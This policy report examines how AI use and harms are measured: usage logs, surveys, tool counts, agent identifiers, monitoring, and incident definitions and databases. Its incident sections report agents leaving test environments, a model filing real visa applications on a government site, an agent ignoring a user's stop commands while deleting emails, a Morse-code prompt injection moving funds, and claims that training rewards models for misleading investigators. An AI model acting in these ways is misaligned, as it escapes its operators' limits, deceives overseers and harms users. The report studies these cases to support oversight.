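Researchers can avoid depending on the developer by asking users for their conversations. WildChat, published in 2024, offered free access to AI assistants and collected about a million ChatGPT conversations with users' consent. Tamkin and colleagues analysed WildChat with Clio and found that requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator, made up a large share of the conversations. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained many attempts to test what models would do. Coding was common in both, but neither closely resembled the use of Claude. People who try a free research website are not typical users, and those with something private to discuss have good reason to avoid it.

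European data protection law gives people a right to their own records, which they can then give to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used 825,000 interactions donated in this way by 300 people, an average of 2,750 each. Records this long let researchers follow the same person over time, and they showed substantial growth in use for health and mental health. However, the sample is small, and people willing to request and hand over their chat history are unusual.

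Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has a much larger panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for the year to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, and health and medicine was the largest of 28 subjects. The panel's size reduces random error but not self-selection bias. Researchers can weight a panel to match the population by age or sex, but not by willingness to share conversations. Somebody planning a fraud is unlikely to join, and Stein and colleagues warn that awareness of sharing itself biases the sample.

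### Surveys, diaries and field tests

Researchers can use surveys to reach people who never use AI and to learn about motives that logs don't record. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 on topics including the use of chatbots for health, and its results represent the whole adult population. But people forget what they did or prefer not to admit it, and those who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree. Having people note each use in a diary as it happens reduces forgetting, but it takes more effort, so busy people are more likely to drop out. Keeping a diary may also change how participants use AI.

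Surveys and logs can give different pictures of the same people. In the June Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so a job title is a poor guide to what someone uses Claude for. The respondents were also far from typical workers. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employment. The researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

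A November 2026 Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions found a similar mismatch in scientific research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Both findings can be correct, because how often people do something can differ from how much they think it matters.

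Surveys and logs cannot easily show whether AI use causes an effect, but a field test with real users can if researchers decide at random who uses what. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduces a project with the MIT Media Lab that combined an analysis of ChatGPT use with a 28-day randomised trial of close to 1,000 people. Very heavy use was correlated with more self-reported dependence. Because the researchers did not assign people to be heavy users, this result does not show whether heavy use leads to dependence, and dependence may also lead to heavy use.

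Participants in a field test know that researchers are studying them, and people who volunteer for a month-long trial may be unusually settled or curious. Field tests also have too few participants to detect rare harms reliably. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies.

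### A dangerous use that appears 100 times

Only the companies' own logs are large enough to contain many examples of a rare use, but the companies' privacy rules may hide it. Suppose that users ask for help with making a toxin in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of one million conversations should contain about 100 of these. If the company hides every group with fewer than 1,000 users, it will hide all of them. Even if each conversation came from a different person, the sample would have to be about ten times as large for the group to be reported. A limit of 50, the example in *CLIOPATRA*, would leave the group in the worldwide total but probably remove it from a breakdown by country.

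The grouping may hide the toxin requests in a large group of ordinary chemistry questions before any size limit applies. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious cases. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the size limits and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A company can see groups that its public statistics leave out, and a regulator could ask how many conversations those groups contain without asking to read them.

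The company could produce that number by having a model search every conversation for one named risk. Suppose the model catches 90% of the toxin requests and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would then flag 90 of the 100 toxin requests, along with 9,999 other conversations. Counting every flag as a toxin request would overestimate the number of requests about a hundredfold.

Reviewers could correct for this by reading a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and scaling up the number of real cases they find. They should find about nine, but chance could easily make that four or fifteen, which would put the estimated total anywhere between about 40 and 150. Even this rough estimate requires someone to read private conversations, and the search covers only risks that someone has thought to name.

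Another remedy is a secure research facility, where approved outsiders analyse sensitive records and staff check the results before releasing them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a more restricted arrangement that the company tried in spring 2026. Three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data using a renamed version of Clio, and the groups analysed the totals. The post's *Appendix* names the groups as laboratories at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections, and Anthropic acknowledged that the arrangement made research slower and used more resources, according to Webull.

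The researchers never saw raw conversations, so they could not check whether a label was right. A facility that lets them read conversations solves this problem, but its staff may still apply a size limit to anything taken out. The regulator would need an advance agreement that exempts certain named risks from this limit.

Differential privacy replaces the size limit with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise to each total so that one person's data make little difference to the result. If two sets of records differ only in one person's data, the probability of any given result can differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a count to which each person adds at most one, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε is enough.

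With ε set to 1, a regulator might see 99 or 102 toxin requests instead of 100, which is accurate enough to act on. But if the 100 requests came from 100 different countries, the noise in each national figure would be larger than the figure itself. If one person can contribute up to 50 conversations, the noise must be 50 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 70, which makes even the worldwide count nearly useless. Each further release about the same people also weakens the privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions, so it suits tables with fixed categories better than an open-ended search for unexpected patterns.

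### What a public body could request

A regulator can learn a good deal without raw logs, provided that it defines each figure precisely.

| Figure | What the request should specify | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use by purpose | Messages or conversations, and which plans | Missing business customers |
| Use in health, recruitment and other sensitive areas | Main subject or any mention | Use through other companies' products |
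| Use by minors | Stated age or estimated age | Children who claim to be adults |
| Conversations showing acute distress | Share of users or of messages, and over what period | False alarms and missed cases |

Stein and colleagues suggest that knowing the share of use for each purpose would help a regulator decide what to deal with first. As with integration data, broad categories protect commercial secrets but may be too broad to act on. "Recruitment", for example, could cover both applicants improving their CVs and employers rejecting applicants. Most recruitment conversations with a consumer chatbot probably come from applicants, so a regulator interested in hiring decisions should instead ask for usage data from firms that sell screening software.

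Use by minors is harder to measure because the developer may know only the age that a user typed in. The Rutgers figures exclude minors. A regulator could ask for two counts, one based on stated age and one on a model's estimate from the conversations, and compare both with a survey of families. The gap between the two counts would give some idea of how many children claim to be adults.

OpenAI has publicly reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that suggested possible suicidal intent, according to an item in FeedBagel's *OpenAI Data Shows ChatGPT Usage Shifting to 73% Non-Work Purposes*. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

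A weekly count of 1.2 million users is large enough to justify a health ministry's attention, but it is hard to interpret without an error rate. If the detection system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Multiplying the weekly count by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The count also does not indicate whether ChatGPT made these people feel worse, helped them or had no effect.

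Besides the rate, a regulator could therefore request the results of clinicians checking a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and the share of confirmed cases in which the assistant directed the user to help. Comparing the rate before and after a model change would be informative too if the company kept the same detection system, though a sudden rise might also follow a news event or a change in who uses the product.

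### Whether companies can flatter themselves

A company that chooses its own categories can make itself look good without publishing anything false. Data from Rutgers University, which has no chatbot to defend, show how much the definition matters. In these data, 10.2% of conversations are mainly about health and medicine. Running a classifier on every conversation and counting emotional support as health gives a share of 22%. Emotional support makes up a fifth of those health conversations, so the share would be nearly 18% without it. A developer could truthfully publish the lowest figure if it feared regulation as a medical adviser, or the highest if it wanted to sell to hospitals.

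Companies also decide which questions to ask, and Anthropic concedes that their published analyses often address their own questions rather than outside researchers'.

Fixed definitions make it harder for a company to choose categories that suit its results. OpenAI's 165 work activities, for example, come from a standard classification of occupational tasks, and a regulator could write similar definitions for health or distress. But a new model may apply the same definition differently. Whenever a company changes the model that labels conversations, it should have the old and new models label the same old conversations and publish the difference. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the results comes from users' behaviour or from the new model's labelling.

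Outside researchers can also try to reproduce the results. Rutgers labels ChatGPT conversations without relying on OpenAI's categories, and a trend that appears in both its panel and OpenAI's data is hard to dismiss as an artifact of either dataset. If the two disagree, the reason may be that the panel's members chose to take part, rather than anything OpenAI did. The three groups in Anthropic's pilot did not have that problem because they studied a sample of real use, but Anthropic collected the data for them, so they could not tell whether the company had left anything out.

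An auditor can check the company's labels by drawing a random sample from the full logs, labeling it without seeing the company's labels and comparing the two. With 1,000 conversations, an auditor could estimate a share of about 10% to within roughly two percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 10% from 22%. If a use occurs only once in 10,000 conversations, the sample would probably contain no examples, so the auditor would also need to sample conversations that the company flagged or nearly flagged. Half of the 200 conversations in Clio's accuracy check came from flagged material for a similar reason, but the company ran that check itself.

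An audit requires an outsider to read some people's private conversations, which most of the methods above are designed to avoid. It is probably justified only for the few figures a regulator would act on, such as the rate of acute distress, and not for the share of people who ask for recipes.

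## Tracing AI agents through tools, identifiers and activity logs

When an AI agent books a trip, it may search several websites, fill in forms and pay. Much of the evidence of what it did therefore ends up with an airline and a bank, outside the chat log. These companies may not know they dealt with an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI.

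The victim of an attack may recognise that an AI agent carried it out but not know whose agent it was. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents involved ran on its models, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

### The UK study of 177,000 agent tools

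A government can learn something about agents without anyone's logs by counting the tools that developers publish for them. An agent needs a tool to do anything beyond producing text, such as reading a calendar or sending a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covered tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more of these tools.

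Most of the data came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. After removing duplicates, unrelated code and projects that no GitHub user had starred, Stein was left with 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by their direct effect.

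| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses data or ideas) | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something outside the agent) | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. Action tools made up only 27% of downloads in November 2024.

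Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools but 5% of server downloads. Most action tools serve occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration, but finance is an exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the new ones handle cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover after a mistake. The institute ran the project with the Bank of England.

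The download figures need more careful interpretation than the tool counts, because Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data and downloads measure installations rather than use. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning might add 20 downloads a month, while a company that keeps its own copy adds none. Tools that run on someone else's server need no download. Stein therefore warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools had a share of about 80% on Smithery, which counts uses, compared with 90% in the download figures.

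The split between reading and acting is also approximate because the study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for reading data and one for sending payments, 1,000 installations count as 9,000 uses of reading tools and 1,000 uses of the payment tool, even if every agent only sends payments.

These counts are probably most useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. A financial regulator that sees payment tools multiplying can ask the tools' makers who uses them. But general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and an agent can use a browser to book a hotel or move money, so the counts don't show which it is doing. Agents may also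 start writing their own tools as they need them, and Stein concedes that the method would then stop being useful.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

To find out what a particular agent did, a regulator needs records from the companies involved. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out three ways to produce these records in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a conceptual analysis. They call for more research into the measures before anyone requires them.

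An agent identifier shows that an agent took part in an interaction, and it may also show which one. In a request to a website, it could be a line of text in the header, the part of the message that describes the sender. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or just to "an AI". They can also attach an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, tools, developers and user.

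Watermarks, an older form of identifier, are hidden patterns in AI-generated images or text. Content provenance information records where a file came from and how it was made. Stein and colleagues want governments to encourage both, along with agent identifiers that outside researchers could analyse. Researchers could, for example, check a sample of online images for watermarks and estimate how many were AI-generated. This estimate would be a minimum because users can often remove watermarks. Watermarks also can't be used to trace actions such as bank transfers, which leave no image or text to mark.

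In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block an action or pause it until the user approves. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. It can also catch patterns across many agents, such as thousands of them withdrawing money at once. The company does not have to store any data to do this.

Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. Investigators can use them to reconstruct events that nobody recognised as a problem at the time. Because an agent can start other agents for parts of a task, the logs also have to show which agent started which. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs should be more detailed for riskier activities.

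### Following one purchase

Suppose the manager of a dental clinic asks an agent to order three boxes of gloves for under $40, and 30 boxes arrive. A small software firm sells the agent, which runs on a model hosted by a cloud company. The agent orders through another firm's purchasing tool and pays with the clinic's card.

| Step | Who could record it | What the record would establish |
|---|---|---|
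| The manager gives the instruction | Application developer | The quantity and price limit requested |
| The model writes the order | Model host, application developer | The model version and the quantity it wrote |
| The tool sends the order | Tool provider | The quantity received and the quantity sent on |
| The shop accepts the order | Shop | The customer account and any agent identifier |
| The clinic's card pays | Payment company | The amount, the time and the shop |

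An investigator can compare the first three records to find where the quantity changed from 3 to 30. If the model wrote "3" and the tool sent "30", the tool is at fault. If the model wrote "30", the cause could be the model, the application developer's instructions to it, or misleading text on the shop's page, so the investigator would need to see everything the model had read. A monitor that enforced the $40 limit would have stopped the order whatever the cause.

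Someone has to join these records first. The payment reference links the shop to the payment company, but the time may be the only link between the order and the model's output. If the cloud company handles 1,000 requests a second and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 4,000 requests could match the order. An identifier sent with the order from the software firm to the shop would narrow these to one.

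The order is harder to trace to the agent if the manager gave it her own password, because the shop's log then records her as the buyer. NIST's cybersecurity blog post *Back to the Future* describes such sharing as common and notes that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human customer. Agents on a personal computer raise the same problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes documentation warning that a local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions".

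Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether it should have been able to make it. An investigator therefore also needs a record of what the agent had permission to do. Contracts and consumer law then determine who pays for anything the agent bought.

### How far adoption has come

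Agents now call tools in a fairly standard way, since 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index support MCP, but they have no comparable standard for identifying themselves. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents and what information an identifier must include (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). By the middle of the year, no single standard for identifying agents had been formally approved, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026).

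Companies that run agents on their own systems already have much of what they need to identify them. NIST's blog post names SPIFFE, which gives each program its own identity, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Agents that act for consumers are harder to identify, because a shop has no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. Work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is at an early stage.

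Governments have the same problem with their own agents. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). At its recent San Francisco meeting, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held only an exploratory session on tracing agents' actions, which Flanagan attended.

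Standards for logs are also at the proposal stage. *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has drafted a voluntary scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. After an incident, members would preserve the agent's prompts, its tool calls, a trace of its steps, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. An Nvidia executive likened the software that surrounds a model and passes on its commands to an aircraft's flight recorder. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, so the companies with the most damaging information may not join.

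### Attribution and data preservation

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations on incident reporting, including that governments legally require more reliable attribution of AI agents and specify what data frontier AI developers must preserve. Attribution means tracing an action to a particular agent and the company behind it. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

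The two duties depend on each other. An identifier might lead an investigator to the right company only after the company has deleted its logs. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that cloud companies were already promising some business customers not to log their data, and that Google kept logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise. If the clinic's gloves took a week to arrive, the record of the model's output would be deleted before the delivery.

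A preservation rule would therefore have to override some of these promises. It might harm privacy less if companies kept records of actions, such as orders and payments, for longer than the text of conversations. Those records would show that the model wrote "30", but not always why.

### Missing identifiers and revealing timestamps

Someone who wants to hide an agent can delete its identifier or copy another agent's. The agent can also avoid the channels built for software by using a shop's ordinary website, as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted source, and that an independent body could certify identifiers for free, as one already does for secure websites. They also warn that such refusals might force people to use agents from a few approved companies, whatever those companies' logging practices.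 Requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, would reduce that pressure.

Identifiers that work well create a privacy problem. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all this, but an identifier shared by several services would let someone combine these details.

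Removing the identifier from published data may not hide a person's identity, because the times of their actions can be enough to find them. Suppose 100,000 agents each make ten purchases a day at random times, and a researcher publishes the log with a random code in place of each user's name. A colleague who knows the exact minute of three of the clinic manager's purchases could look for a code with purchases at all three times. Any other given agent has about a one in three million chance of matching, so there is roughly a 97% chance that only the manager's code fits.

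Rounding the times to the nearest hour would leave about 4,000 matching codes, but would make it impossible to match the glove order to the model's output. Each company should probably keep the exact times and release them only for a particular investigation. Chan and colleagues propose something similar for records that identify users, with a third party approving each request.

None of these measures covers an agent that someone runs at home on a downloaded model, although a cloud company might notice a customer running thousands of agents on its servers. Employers can search their own machines for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes configuration files that show an agent is installed even when it is not running, but the paper's detector misses tools that a programmer has set up inside a single project.

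### Reporting beyond frontier developers

The shop, the tool provider and the payment company still see what a home-built agent does. This is a good reason to collect reports from them as well as from the developers of the largest models, as Matias and Zhang argue in their October 2026 memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. The memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. A small model with access to a bank account can do damage that a large model without tools cannot. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, and that the law should consider an agent's autonomy, tools and setting.

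They cite the UK tool study as evidence of how far agents have spread. They describe half of "downloaded agents" as built for unconstrained environments, but the study counted downloads of tools. They argue for reports from the whole supply chain because developers can see little of incidents with open-weight models, so that argument does not depend on the figure.

Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. If they are right, an agent's explanation of the glove order is weak evidence, and the tool provider's record of what it received is much better.

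Wider reporting would involve many small firms with no experience of it. There are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Cost matters most for a business like the glove shop, which gains little from filing a report and could not name the agent in it without an identifier.

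## Incident and misuse data: what is counted and recorded

The glove shop has to know whether the order for 30 boxes counts as an incident before it can report it. Under some definitions it does, because the clinic lost money. Under others, it depends on whether the agent broke a limit its operator had set. Two sources that publish counts of "AI incidents" may therefore be counting different events.

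### Three definitions and three cases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, bases its definition on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

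- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss counts as harm to property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, along with general risks.

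Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish hazards from incidents. In their scheme, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. An incident is either a harm event, which caused harm, or a near miss, which could have but did not. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make a similar distinction. They class a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction as a near miss, and the release of an untested system as a hazard. They would require companies to report near misses but make reporting hazards voluntary.

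In October 2026, NIST published US federal guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines incidents by whether control was compromised, not by harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's term for AI.) A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

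Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a qualified applicant, a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user falls ill, and an agent gets out of its assigned test environment but damages nothing.

| Case | OECD | Wei and Heim | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful loan refusal | Incident | Harm event | Not a control incident |
| Harmful medical advice | Incident | Harm event | Not a control incident |
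| Agent leaves its environment | Hazard | Near miss | Control incident |

The loan refusal is an OECD incident if it cost the applicant money or broke discrimination law. It isn't a control incident, because the model did the job the bank gave it, though badly. The chatbot also did its job badly. A company that had forbidden its chatbot to give medical advice might argue that the answer broke a limit, but the US definition covers agents that act, so a bad answer alone probably wouldn't qualify. If a pharmacist had noticed the dose before the user took it, the OECD would class the case as a hazard, and Wei and Heim would call it a near miss.

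The agent's escape is a hazard or a near miss only if it could have led to harm, for instance because the agent could reach a live payment system. Under the US guidance, the escape is a full incident if it was "significant", even if it could not have led to harm. If a monitor had stopped the agent at the last moment, the event would have been a control near miss.

A consumer protection agency needs a definition based on harm because it handles cases like those of the applicant and the patient. An agency concerned with loss of control over powerful AI agents cannot wait until harm occurs, so the US definition suits it better. Governments will probably need both definitions, but adding the two totals would count some events twice, such as when an AI agent escapes control and then empties a bank account.

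### Why control incidents are separate from cybersecurity incidents

US agencies already defined a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or a violation of security policies. An escaped AI agent could easily meet that definition. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident by its origin in the AI system itself, and a cybersecurity incident by what is under threat, such as a server or the data on it.

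An event can be both a control incident and a conventional intrusion, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions. But an agent can also make an unauthorised payment, contact strangers or move machinery without breaking into anything. Hoefer points to a real control incident without a conventional intrusion, in which a model filed visa applications on a live government website. Its practice form had failed to load, so it found the real one. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

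When someone attacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it then obeys, the agencies consider the agent's actions instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, added two cases in mid-2026 that show the difference between such an attack and an agent acting against its user's instructions. In one, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. In the other, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop. The database's editor puts both under one heading, which also covers cybersecurity and operational misuse, although the trading bot needs better protection against strangers' instructions and the email agent needs a working stop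 command.

The distinction is harder to apply during an investigation. To show that an action was uninstructed, investigators have to rule out hidden instructions in everything the agent read. They also have to decide what "significant" means, and the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

The terms "SI incident" and "SI control incident" are also easy to confuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on "SI incidents", a broader category that includes attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions. A count of SI incidents could therefore be far higher than a count of SI control incidents from the same companies.

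### What a useful report contains

In 2025 the OECD and CSET each published a list of what an incident report should contain. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible fields from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, ask for more technical detail, including documents that describe the system, the model and its training data, because news reports rarely contain this information.

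Most of what a regulator needs fits into seven fields. The table fills them in for the chatbot case.

| Field | Example | What it enables |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Product name and model version | Linking reports about the same model |
| Deployment setting | Free consumer app, no clinician involved | Finding other products with the same risk |
| Sequence of events | Question, answer, dose, illness | Seeing where a safeguard could have worked |
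| Harm | One person, two nights in hospital | Deciding which cases come first |
| Detection | A doctor asked about the dose three days later | Finding out how long problems go unnoticed |
| Cause | The model confused two drugs | Choosing a remedy |
| Remedy | The developer changed the model's instructions | Checking whether the problem returns |

The OECD makes the system's name and version optional, along with the date and the organisations responsible. This is understandable in a form that anyone may fill in, because a rejected loan applicant, for example, may not know which model the bank uses. Even a well-informed victim may leave out the model's name. In late October 2026, agents from a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, names no models because Epoch had not verified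 which were involved.

Without the model version, a regulator cannot tell whether ten incident reports concern one faulty model or ten different ones. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for members of the public. A regulator could do the same and require the version only from companies.

Severity is hard to express in a single word. Dixon and Frase break it down into seven factors:

- whether the harm can be put right
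- how acute it was
- whether it fell mainly on one group
- how many people it could have reached
- how long it lasted
- how often it happened
- whether people could challenge the result or opt out.

Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. One wrongful loan refusal may be a minor incident. If the same model wrongly refuses 5,000 people from one district over a year, and none of them can appeal, the harm is much worse, even though each refusal looks the same in its own report.

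For the cause, the OECD's form lists several possible links between the system and the incident, and a person can select more than one. The system may be the direct cause or a contributing factor, or it may have failed to act, like a fraud detector that misses a theft. Other options cover misuse, overreliance, legal breaches, and mistakes by developers, operators or users. In the chatbot case, the patient would probably select "direct cause", while the company might point to a warning on the screen and select "overreliance". Because both answer before anyone has investigated, Dixon and Frase recommend that an independent agency investigate significant incidents. It would make sense to mark the cause as provisional until an investigation is complete.

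Neither list has a separate field for when and how someone noticed the problem. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A report that gave only the dates of the tip and the notification would make the company look slow to tell the police, when most of the delay came from failing to notice the tip.

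### How three public collections find their cases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also look for cases. A person reviews each case before it enters the database, and the editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. Many entries come from the news, but some come from an organisation's own notice, such as the Japanese city of Toyooka's announcement that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.

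The OECD's monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 (OECD), more than ten times the database's highest incident number. Software collects news articles, and AI writes the summaries and classifies each event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD describes the result as a monitor of "media discourse", and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of errors and omissions.

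MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a third project, which uses language models to classify cases in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and harm, and scores their severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). This makes the cases easier to search and compare. The project collects no cases of its own, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database has not been independently confirmed.

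### What distorts the counts

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* differs in size from the AI Incident Database partly because of what it counts as a hazard. In mid-September 2026, the top 17 entries in the monitor covered three days of news, and the monitor counted eight of them as hazards. These included a warning from China's spy chief, a call for regulation from the UN's human rights chief and concerns about a new Meta agent. None of the eight described a specific event that had nearly caused harm. The sample is small, but it suggests that the monitor's total could rise simply because more public figures are giving speeches about AI.

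The monitor is designed to combine articles about the same event into a single entry, but it does not always do so. Two of the eight hazards, both dated 12 September, describe essentially the same calls by the heads of AI companies to slow development. The software's labels can also be questionable. When researchers demonstrated that AI tools could match voters in Georgia to their ballots, the software classed the demonstration as an incident rather than a hazard.

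The monitor's total can also fall. A view whose newest item was from 14 September showed about 17,629 entries, while another OECD view, with an item from 16 September, showed about 17,048. Downloading all the data at once is therefore a more reliable way to measure a trend than comparing totals from different days.

Human editors avoid some of these errors, but their choices also affect the numbers. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 in the following three months and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of almost half in less than a year. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters of new entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After noticing fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Some new entries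 also describe old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The database records both the date of each event and the date of entry, and researchers should use the event date when they study trends.

The database's editors found the Kosovo cases only because one of them looked for local stories that the foreign press had ignored. The database may be missing many cases in countries where nobody has done this, so those countries may appear safer than they are.

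Counting incidents also gives equal weight to very different events. One entry concerns a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another concerns a Florida couple whom scammers tricked with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Working out how many people AI has harmed would require the number of victims from every report. Many entry titles contain the words "reportedly" or "allegedly", so the total includes claims that may turn out to be false.

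News coverage favours harms that are easy to report on, such as a fake video of a president, over harms that usually only the affected person knows about, such as a loan refusal. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 27 involved scams and impersonation, while only five involved employment, pricing, profiling and other economic harms. One of those five was an allegation that a firm's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants.

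Press interest also changes over time. The OECD reports that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that relative attention has shifted among them. A theme might lose attention because the harm became rarer, or because it became too common to be news.

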